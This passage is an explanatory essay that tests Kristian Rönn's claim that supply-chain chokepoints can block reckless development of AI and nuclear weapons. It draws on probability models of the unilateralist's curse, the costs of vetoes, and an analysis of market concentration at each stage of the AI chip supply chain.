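# Supply-chain interdependence as a safeguard against unilateral development of dangerous technologies

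## What the argument says and where it comes from

Supply-chain interdependence means that producers rely on one another for parts, materials, machines and skills. Some writers on global risk see this as a safeguard. Nuclear weapons, the most capable AI systems and similar technologies need inputs from many specialised suppliers, often in several countries. Anyone who wants to build one recklessly therefore needs the cooperation of others, who may refuse.

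Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who once worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this argument in his book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024). In his summary of the book on LessWrong, an online forum where many people write about AI risk, he argues that nobody can develop technologies like AI or nuclear weapons in isolation because the work depends on too many separate participants. If a key supplier, investor or skilled worker refuses to take part, the project stops. Rönn calls each such participant a "governance node" because each one offers a chance to govern the technology.

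Rönn illustrates the argument with Andy George, a YouTube video maker who set out to make a chicken sandwich from scratch, growing the ingredients, raising the chicken and making the bread. It took him six months and $1,500. Rönn adds that a smartphone is so much more complex that hardly anyone could make one alone. He then applies this reasoning to weapons. Nuclear weapons depend on uranium, and advanced AI depends on AI chips, processors built for training and running AI models, which only a few companies produce. He concludes that as long as somebody controls these inputs, no rogue can build a doomsday weapon "without the complicity of others". He extends the list to laboratory equipment for bioweapons and fossil fuels for climate change.

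These examples vary in strength. George did finish his sandwich, so his experiment showed only how much money and time it takes to do without suppliers, and a government can spend far more of both than one person can. Fossil fuels are a weak example because so many countries and firms sell them that a buyer refused by one seller can go to another. Uranium and AI chips are stronger examples, but even there the conclusion holds only "as long as" someone keeps control of the input, and interdependence alone does not ensure that anyone will.

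Rönn has since made the role of the supplier more explicit. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), a podcast interview, he compared every essential supplier to a voter, because the whole chain collapses if one of them judges the project dangerous and pulls out. He added that chipmakers would have to know where their chips end up and what the buyers do with them, and that supply chains today are too opaque for that. His present company, Lucid Computing, develops technology to track AI chips that fall under export controls (laws that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it), so he has a commercial interest in chip tracking.

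### Why suppliers and not a world government

Rönn arrives at suppliers by elimination. His larger subject is the multipolar trap, in which each competitor does something harmful because it would otherwise lose to a rival who does. As an example, he cites the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, who signed a statement that listed the dangers of AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear weapons, but did not sign a separate call to pause development. He looks for a way out among the biologist Martin Nowak's five mechanisms by which cooperation evolves. Kinship works within families, the direct exchange of favours between pairs, and close networks in small groups. That leaves two mechanisms with global reach: a dominant authority that punishes defectors by force, and reputation, where everybody shuns those who have behaved badly.

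Rönn distrusts world government. States seldom give up power willingly, which is why conquest has built most empires, and the United Nations cannot police its strongest members. A world government whose only task was to prevent catastrophe might also become a tyranny. To illustrate this risk, Rönn borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-Tech Panopticon", a thought experiment in which every person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers review anything suspicious. Rönn acknowledges that Bostrom meant it to provoke debate about the trade-off between freedom and safety.

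On another podcast, The Jim Rutt Show (*Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*), Rönn said he likes refusal by suppliers because it puts factories and shipments under scrutiny, not private lives. Suppliers would learn whom to refuse from a "reputational market", where participants bet on the good and harm a company will do. He does not think this would be enough, and he has worked in support of central rules such as the European Union's AI Act. When Rutt proposed that states open all their facilities to inspection, Rönn liked the idea but thought it would probably still need a central enforcer, which he had hoped to avoid.

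### Value chains, chokepoints and vetoes

A global value chain is the sequence of firms, often in many countries, that each add a part or a step to a finished product. Rönn gives the example of an AI company that buys AI chips from a designer such as Nvidia, in the United States. Nvidia relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuit patterns on silicon with lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. ASML has suppliers too, and every firm in the chain needs investors and engineers.

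A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or very few suppliers control and that buyers find hard to replace. In a *Foreign Affairs* article on economic warfare, Edward Fishman says a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a leading share of the market. His examples are the dollar, which is used in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions; Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips; and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need.

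A supplier veto is a supplier's power to stop a project by withholding an essential input. A large market share does not necessarily give a supplier this power. If Nvidia turns a builder away, the builder can still approach other chip suppliers, so Nvidia's refusal is a veto only if those firms also refuse or their chips cannot do the job. Most suppliers in a chain have no veto. If a company that makes server racks objects to a project, the builder can buy racks elsewhere. Rönn's image of the vote therefore applies only to a handful of essential suppliers, and the first task in any real case is to identify them.

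### Two older ideas behind the claim

Scholars of international relations had already developed the argument's two claims, that nobody can build the most advanced weapons alone and that whoever holds a key position can shut others out.

The first half of the argument comes from Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. States have traditionally preferred to make their own arms so that foreigners can't interrupt the supply and rivals can't easily get the technology. In the three decades before Brooks published *Producing Security* (2005), multinational companies had spread their production across borders by dividing the work among foreign affiliates, subcontracting to foreign suppliers and forming alliances with foreign firms. Brooks concluded that no state, not even a great power, could any longer stay at the cutting edge of military technology without substantially internationalising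 its weapons production.

That finding is strong but narrower than the safeguard needs, because it concerns the cutting edge, and a state can do terrible damage with much older weapons. The alliances between firms that Brooks describes were also largely confined to North America, Western Europe and Japan, so the foreigners on whom an American arms maker depended were likely to be allies. Dependence may not restrain the strongest party either. *United States Hegemony and New Economics Defense* argues that Washington encourages the globalisation of arms production because it extends American political influence. Modern weapons are so complex, and so much cheaper to make at scale, that their production tends towards monopoly, and the prime contractors who assemble the finished systems dominate the supply chain. If this is right, the state at the centre gains more leverage over its suppliers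 than they gain over it.

In *Producing Security*, Brooks finds that shared production promotes peace among the great powers but is, on balance, harmful among developing countries. His later book, *The Political Economy of Security* (2026), examines sixteen pathways from economic factors to conflict. Dartmouth's *New Books Network Podcast* (2026) summarises the result as mixed, with globalised manufacturing helping in some circumstances and hurting in others. A review in Professional Security raises the concern that globalised production could help weapons proliferate. This would undermine the safeguard, because a supply chain that spreads work over many countries can also spread the ability to do that work.

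The second half comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They start with the shape of networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or firms, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because a service is worth more when many others use it and because the busiest nodes have learned the most. As a result, a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the resulting condition as one where an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

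Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973 for speed and security, and partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and leaving had become almost unthinkable. The founders had unintentionally created a larger dependence that governments could use. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

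Besides the hub itself, a state needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Farrell and Newman observe that the United States could collect vast amounts of information from the internet but lacked the institutions to cut other countries out of it. Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for a single point of control. Targets also respond, as China did when it began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from global supply chains. Farrell and Newman's later article *The Weaponized World Economy* warns that other powers could now use chokepoints of their own against the United States.

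Rönn's argument combines elements of two conflicting accounts of the world economy. In an older liberal view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, dependence tends to be mutual and power disperses across the network. Farrell and Newman wrote against this view. Rönn is close to Keohane and Nye when he writes that nobody truly holds power independently, but his best examples, the few chip designers and the one Dutch maker of lithography machines, are the concentrated hubs that Farrell and Newman describe. This matters for safety because whoever controls a hub can use it for their own purposes. A government with authority over the supply of AI chips could halt a rival's reckless project and continue an equally reckless one at home.

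### Who is the "single actor"?

Rönn writes of a "single rogue actor" and elsewhere of "any single player". Either phrase can mean a person, a firm, a state or a bloc of states that coordinate their export rules closely enough to count as one decision-maker. The claim that a single actor cannot build the technology alone changes greatly depending on which is meant.

The argument is almost beyond dispute when applied to one person. Nobody working alone mines and enriches uranium and then machines a warhead, or designs and manufactures an AI chip.

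The argument is still persuasive when applied to a firm, at least where there are few sellers. In Rönn's hypothetical example, TSMC stops supplying chips to a company called Irresponsible AI Inc. because TSMC is worried about its own access to ASML's machines. A private company cannot order TSMC to deliver and could hardly build an equivalent. Its best hope would be a friendly government willing to pressure TSMC.

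A state can also compel suppliers within its borders, spend without regard to profit, use spies and smugglers, and accept delays or older technology. Brooks's finding implies that a state working alone will fall behind the frontier, but not that it will fail. Rönn himself told Clearer Thinking that China, cut off from the most advanced AI chips, is racing to build a completely independent semiconductor supply chain.

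The claim nearly fails when applied to a bloc. According to Rönn, the United States and its allies dominate the design and manufacture of high-end chips, while China and its allies control most of the minerals and raw materials they require. He expects this mutual need to bring the two sides to negotiate, perhaps even to found a joint AI consortium. But outsiders can block only one stage of the American-led chain, the supply of raw materials, and only while the bloc has no other source. The designers, manufacturers and toolmakers are all inside the bloc, so none of them will refuse to cooperate if it acts as one.

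The sandwich example is weakest as evidence about the actors who matter most. The larger the builder, from a single person up to a bloc of countries, the fewer of its necessary suppliers are outsiders, and the more money and time it has to replace them.

### Five conditions

Against any given builder, the safeguard works only if all of the following hold:

1. **The builder lacks an input.** The project needs something that the builder does not own, has not stockpiled and cannot already make.
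2. **Its holder will refuse.** The supplier has to know what the input is for, and must be willing to lose the sale or answer to a government that forbids it.
3. **The refusal holds.** No smuggler, reseller or competing supplier delivers the input anyway, and no government overrules the supplier.
4. **No substitute arrives in time.** A different method or home production would come too late to matter. How late is too late depends on the builder's patience as well as on the technology.
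5. **Nobody can copy the product without the chain.** Software is the obvious difficulty, and Rönn concedes that it copies easily, which is why he would govern AI through chips. A trained AI model consists of numbers, its model weights, and whoever obtains a copy can run it without repeating the work that produced it.

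## The arithmetic of needing everyone's consent

Rönn's safeguard depends on how many separate parties have to agree before a dangerous project can go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the best-known analysis of this kind of problem, starts from the opposite case, in which one party is enough. In its example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and does it anyway, which affects everyone. The paper's term "unilateralist's curse" means that when many actors can each do something alone, somebody is too likely to do it, even if all of them mean well.

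### When one actor is enough

Suppose that n actors can each carry out a project alone, and that each will do so with probability p, whatever the others decide. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With five actors and p = 10%, this comes to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty actors it is 88%.

In the paper's model, p comes from honest error. Nobody knows the project's true value, so each actor estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the project is harmful, p is the chance that an actor's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single actor gets it wrong about 16% of the time. Among four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The average of their estimates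 may be close to the truth, but the most optimistic actor decides whether the project happens, and the highest estimate tends to exceed the truth by more as the group grows. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done the same but had not.

Real people seem to fall into this trap. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants who could impose a risky event on everyone usually did so too readily, relying on their own information even when others might know more. They were more careful when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. That is mildly encouraging for chokepoints,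 where a supplier can hardly claim that somebody else would have sold the part. But the experiments tested whether people would impose a risk themselves, not whether they would sell a component to someone who might.

Fear of a catastrophe can also lead people to act rather than hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a developer believes its system is safer than its rival's. The worse that developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to deploy first. A supplier who thinks this way would be more eager to sell to the developer it trusts, though Rönn expects the same fear to make suppliers refuse.

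### When a project needs a whole chain

A builder who depends on a value chain needs a yes at every stage. Suppose a project has k stages, stage i has m_i suppliers, and each supplier independently agrees to sell with probability q. One willing supplier per stage is enough, so the builder fails at a stage only if everyone there refuses, which happens with probability (1 − q)^m_i. The chance of getting through the stage is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^m_i, the same expression as for the unilateralist's curse. Since the builder has to get through all the stages, the chance that the project goes ahead is the product

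[1 − (1 − q)^m_1] × [1 − (1 − q)^m_2] × … × [1 − (1 − q)^m_k]

Engineers use the same arithmetic for machines that need every part to work but have spares. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) loosely compares structures for approving projects to the design of reliable systems from unreliable components.

The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates of how real suppliers behave. With q = 0.5, each supplier in effect tosses a coin.

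| Chain | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Five stages, one independent supplier at each | 3% |
| Five stages, three independent suppliers at each | 51% |
| Five stages, one government deciding for all suppliers | 50% |
| Five stages, ten independent suppliers at four of them and one at the fifth | 50% |
| Fifty stages, ten independent suppliers at each | 95% |

In the first row, the builder needs consent from all five suppliers, each with an independent 50% chance of agreeing, so the chance of success is 0.5^5, or about 3%. With three suppliers at each stage, the builder needs only one of them to agree, so the chance of passing one stage is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%, and the chance of passing all five is about 51%.

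Protection against a reckless builder depends on how many independent decisions can each stop the project. Counting suppliers or parts is a misleading way to measure this. Going from five suppliers to fifteen makes the builder's task much easier. A product with fifty parts is harder to make alone than one with five, but a builder who can choose among ten sellers for each part will get all fifty 95% of the time. Rönn's smartphone example has this weakness, since it does not show that anyone could stop a customer from buying the parts. In the fourth row, nearly all the protection comes from the one stage with a single supplier. For AI chips, then, having few firms that can perform a given step matters more than having many steps.

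Suppliers who answer to the same authority do not make separate decisions. If all three suppliers at a stage are in one country and its government bans the sale, the builder loses all three at once. With a different government in charge of each of the five stages, the builder's chance falls from 51% back to 3%. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the engineering equivalent, in which one shared cause disables several components, so having spares does not help. But if a single government controls all five stages, only one refusal is possible instead of five, and the builder's chance rises from 3% to 50%. If that government is itself the builder, as with a bloc that controls its own supply chain, the chance is close to 100%.

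Suppliers may also be linked more loosely because they read the same news, hear the same official warnings and worry about the same customers. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), acknowledges that real actors are unlikely to have independent information. If suppliers tend to agree, the chance that all of them consent in a chain with one supplier per stage is between 3% and 50%.

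The builder's chances also depend on whether parts from different suppliers work together. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) considers an organisation with m separate units, where a project goes ahead if all n layers of any one unit approve it. If each layer approves with probability p, the project's chance is 1 − (1 − p^n)^m. The same formula applies to three chains of five suppliers if each chain's parts work only with one another. If each supplier has a 50% chance of agreeing, the builder then has a 9% chance of success, compared with 51% if it can mix parts from all three chains.

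### The price of a veto

Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. Where any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic party decides, and good projects fail too often. If five sole suppliers each independently refuse a good project 10% of the time, together they block 41% of good projects. The paper's examples include the Norse god Baldr, who stays in the underworld because one giantess will not weep for him, and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

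Treaties that need every signatory are another example. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the treaty has 179 parties, but nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, are still missing. Even if each of the 44 had independently been 95% likely to ratify, the treaty would have had only about a 10% chance of entering into force.

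Anyone who needs unanimous consent must therefore persuade the most reluctant party. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) proves a version of this for a project that several agents must all accept. The agents in its model differ only in how favourably they view the project, so whatever persuades the most reluctant one also persuades the rest.

Useful products can have long supply chains too. The chief executive of Pfizer (2021) wrote in an open letter that the company's COVID-19 vaccine needed 280 materials and components from suppliers in 19 countries. If each had come from a single independent supplier with a 99% chance of agreeing, Pfizer would have had about a 6% chance of getting them all. Yet it had already shipped some 450 million doses, and the chief executive complained of scarce materials, not of suppliers who refused to sell.

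Whether vetoes are worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Sah and Stiglitz compare an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must. Requiring both stops more bad projects but loses more good ones. It is the better rule when bad projects are common or when they do much more harm than good projects do good. Suppose a project needs supplies at five stages, each with a single supplier who independently agrees to 90% of good projects and 50% of bad ones. Together the suppliers let through 59% of the good projects and 3% of the bad ones. If each stage has three such suppliers and needs only one to agree, over 99% of the good projects get through, but so do 51% of the bad ones. For a technology that could kill millions of people, losing two-fifths of the good projects may be acceptable. But the same chips or uranium can serve either kind of project,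 and a supplier who cannot tell good projects from bad ones blocks both equally often.

Holders of a veto can also demand payment for their consent. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, argued that many Moscow storefronts stood empty, while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods, because too many owners could each keep others out. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modeled this problem as a village car park where drivers need a green permit from one owner and a red permit from another. Each owner sets a price without considering the other's lost sales. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, n such owners reduce use of the car park to 1/(n + 1) of what it would be if parking were free. That means half with one owner, a third with two and a sixth with five. Together, the five owners earn little more than half of what a single owner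 would, so they would all gain by agreeing on one combined price.

This weakens the safeguard. A supplier that sells its consent stops only the builders who cannot pay, and the richest builders may be the most dangerous. If suppliers agree on a joint price to avoid the waste, they are no longer independent.

A more general objection is that people who defy the consensus often do good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, cites Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, though they suspect that unilateral successes are easier to remember than failures. The post says that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but describes well-meaning people who act alone as a minor part of that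 danger.

### What a careful supplier should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could launch or spoil a project alone should be less ready to do so. The parties can pool what they know before deciding. If they cannot talk to one another, each can set a stricter threshold. In one of the paper's examples, an actor that would otherwise go ahead whenever it estimated the project's value above zero should require an estimate above 0.54 if two actors could go ahead, or above 1 if four could. The parties can also defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

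How this principle applies to a supplier depends on whether it has competitors. A supplier with competitors should demand stronger evidence before it sells, because its sale can let the builder through that stage even if all the others refuse. A sole supplier can stop the whole project by refusing, so it should be more doubtful of its own objections. Armstrong (2016) makes the same point in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, writing that actors who could each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits. This is awkward for Rönn, because only sole suppliers can stop a project by refusing on their own.

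A joint decision would ease the problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, considers fifteen researchers who must each decide whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper, and who each judge it correctly 75% of the time. If everyone follows their own judgement, a harmful paper is published 99% of the time. A strategic researcher would ask why nobody else had published, and so would publish only about 15% of the time when the paper seemed safe. If all fifteen did this, the risk would fall to about 43%, while a majority vote would reduce it to 2%. Suppliers who voted could stop a project that most of them thought dangerous without letting one pessimist block a good one, but they would have to trust one another to respect the result.

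Armstrong thinks existing institutions, such as treaty negotiations and drug trials, already limit many of these problems. He believes the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI is all three.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single round of requests. A builder refused this year can ask again next year, when the supplier may have new managers or a new government. If the five sole suppliers decided afresh every year, the builder's 3% chance would grow to 47% over twenty years.

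The number of suppliers at a stage can also change, for example from one to two if the builder finds a substitute.

Theft and smuggling bypass consent. If the builder had a 20% chance of stealing or smuggling each part that a sole supplier refused to sell, its chance of getting every part would rise from 3% to 8%.

Copying has the largest effect, because it brings back the original unilateralist's curse. If a hundred people had copies and each had a 1% chance of misusing theirs, the chance that at least one would misuse it would be about 63%.

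## The AI chip supply chain, stage by stage

AI chips should be one of the best cases for this safeguard if protection depends on how few independent suppliers could refuse to supply at the narrowest stage. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the AI chip supply chain among the most complex and globalised in the world. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany together have an advantage at nearly every step, but no country, including the United States, could easily move the whole chain within its borders. Only a handful of firms can make a profit at the state of the art, because costs keep rising, only large producers can spread them over enough chips, and expertise is concentrated in a few places.

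### From ore to wafer

An AI chip begins as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Smelters use a great deal of electricity to turn it into silicon metal. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts China's share of the world's silicon metal at 87 percent.

Silicon metal is too impure for chips, so chemical companies, mainly in Germany, the United States and Japan, purify it until fewer than about one atom in a billion is not silicon. Wafer makers then melt it, pull a single large crystal out of the melt and slice it into discs 30 centimetres across. Five firms make 90 percent of these wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. A newcomer has to match their purity and flatness, then wait while chipmakers test its wafers, since a bad batch can spoil months of work.

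Other minerals go into the chip in small amounts. Copper forms most of the wiring, and tungsten connects the wiring to the transistors. China mines 79 percent of the world's tungsten and produces 99 percent of its primary gallium, a metal that refineries can recover when turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Gallium is Akimitsu's main example of a mineral chokepoint, though the processor is silicon. Manufacturers use gallium mostly in other components, such as efficient power supplies and the lasers in optical links, so a shortage would first affect the equipment around the AI chip.

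### Design software and lithography

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips but own no factories that could make them. Their engineers need specialised software to place the billions of transistors on a chip. Three companies have 74 percent of the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based subsidiary of a German company. A rival would need decades' worth of code and close cooperation with the chip factories, because the software has to model each factory's manufacturing process exactly. Software is easier to steal than a machine, but a stolen copy soon becomes outdated as those processes change.

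The factory next transfers the design onto the wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5.

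EUV light is hard to produce and steer. Inside an EUV machine, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors each absorb about 30 percent of the light that reaches them, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten reflections. The laser therefore has to be very powerful, and the mirrors have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre.

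ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it buys the parts that are hardest to make from other companies. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and TRUMPF makes the lasers, while ASML's American subsidiary Cymer developed the light source. Either Zeiss or TRUMPF could halt production of the machines by withholding its parts. Both also depend on ASML, because nobody else buys these parts in quantity. A newcomer would have to recreate this group of companies, which took roughly two decades to make EUV work in commercial production.

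The Dutch, German and American governments could each try to block a sale, but they count as three independent checks only if they decide separately.

### Fabrication, memory and packaging

TSMC, in Taiwan, turns blank wafers into processors in many hundreds of steps over about three months. Akimitsu reports that Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity for logic chips, the kind that calculate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share alone at about 90 percent. Competing with TSMC takes practice as well as the tens of billions of dollars that a new factory costs. Early wafers from a new process contain many defective chips, and a manufacturer learns to reduce the defects by making more wafers, so the firm with the most customers learns fastest. Samsung and Intel have the money and long experience but still trail TSMC.

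Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the price of a finished wafer at around $20,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Each wafer yields dozens of processors. For AI work, these processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking thin memory chips and running thousands of tiny vertical connections through the stack. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make it in large volumes. All three were already major producers of ordinary memory, a business in which most of their former competitors went bankrupt or sold their operations.

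Packaging connects the processor to the memory stacks beside it. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, does this with a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI, virtually all high-end AI chips go through CoWoS. A failed attempt can ruin both the processor and the memory, so mistakes are expensive and experienced packagers have an advantage.

These three inputs differ in how much of the supply goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other wafers became processors for phones, computers and ordinary servers. Withholding memory or packaging is therefore a more precise way to try to stop a reckless AI project than withholding wafers. A supplier that withheld advanced wafers from a whole country would also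 cut off its phone makers, and a buyer could hide an order for AI processors among many others.

A shortage can be temporary rather than a permanent chokepoint. TSMC more than quadrupled its CoWoS packaging capacity, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, by expanding a process it already knew. Outsiders have found it much harder to build such capacity, and Chinese firms are now trying to develop their own replacements for every stage from design software to packaging.

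### The data centre and the training run

Finished AI chips go into servers, and thousands of fast network links join the servers into one system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

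Buildings and servers have many suppliers, but electricity is harder to get. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Grid operators and local authorities can therefore delay a large data centre, but they usually decide based on capacity and cost and have no particular reason to ask what models it will train.

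The training run needs no new physical input. A developer loads its software and data onto the chips and runs them for weeks or months. It does not have to own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies can refuse to serve a developer, and unlike a mine or a wafer maker, they can know which customer is using their machines and how many it is using. This check does not apply to a developer with its own data centre.

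### How concentrated each stage is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum, while a market with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight, so a market where one supplier has 70 percent and three have 10 percent each scores 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its score exceeds 1,800.

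Akimitsu applies the index to the whole chain, with values as of July 2026:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal to this many equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
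| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Concentration is low among the best-known companies and much higher among their suppliers. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities can do least about the most concentrated layers, because these are abroad or controlled by a foreign state.

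The main figures agree reasonably well with other sources. For packaging, an analyst quoted in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* also gives Taiwanese companies 90 percent in 2024, but this excludes the assembly of memory stacks, most of which happens in South Korea. Including it lowers Taiwan's share to 77 percent, which would contribute 5,929 points to the index instead of 8,100. Packaging would still be highly concentrated, but further from a monopoly. The analyst expects Taiwan's share to stay near 70 percent until 2030.

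The memory figure is also plausible. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give exactly 4,174. Micron reported nearly $2 billion in sales of high-bandwidth memory for a quarter in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole market was then worth $8 billion to $9.5 billion a quarter, which implies that Micron's share was 21 to 25 percent. This check is only partly independent, because Akimitsu and Epoch AI both use market shares from Counterpoint Research.

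Sources disagree most about chip designers. Akimitsu gives one firm 86 percent of the market for AI chips, close to Fishman's figure for Nvidia, whereas Epoch AI attributes just over 60 percent of total AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon have designed chips mainly for their own data centres, and a count of chips sold on the open market leaves those out. A builder refused chips by Nvidia could turn to other designers, but they need the same packaging lines and the same three memory makers as Nvidia.

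The lowest score is also the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, so it misses everyone who uses a chatbot directly. It also measures popularity, which matters less for safety than the ability to train a frontier model.

Whether shares are counted by firm or by country matters even more for the safeguard. The cloud market looks open when counted by firm, with a score of 1,410, but its three largest companies are all American and answer to one government. Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages report that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those two shares alone give an index of 5,284 by country. The pattern is similar for AI developers, for whom Akimitsu finds an index of around 490 by firm in 2025 but more than 5,500 by country in the first half of 2026.

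Gallium has the reverse problem. Its figure of 9,804 reflects China's national share, which may be split among several companies. None of them could block a foreign buyer alone, so the veto exists only when Beijing makes them all refuse to sell.

### Why a cheap mineral can matter

Gallium makes up a negligible part of what a chip costs. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show what follows from this. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, then

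percentage change in the product's cost ≈ θ × percentage change in the input's price

When an input is cheap but has no substitute, losing access to it does far more harm than a large price increase. Suppose, for illustration, that gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of a piece of equipment. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the equipment becomes only 0.9 percent more expensive, which buyers would hardly notice. But if manufacturers can get neither gallium nor a substitute, they cannot make the equipment.

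A country that withholds a cheap mineral gives up little income, so it can easily use its supplier veto. But the low price also makes the veto easier to evade, because buyers can afford to pay a smuggler or a new producer many times the normal price, and they can stockpile. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, so a warehouse could hold several years' supply for a whole industry. A builder who plans ahead can remove this chokepoint far more easily than the one at ASML.

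Geology explains little of the concentration. Akimitsu compares the index for reserves, meaning deposits that companies could mine profitably at current prices, with the index for mining and for refining:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

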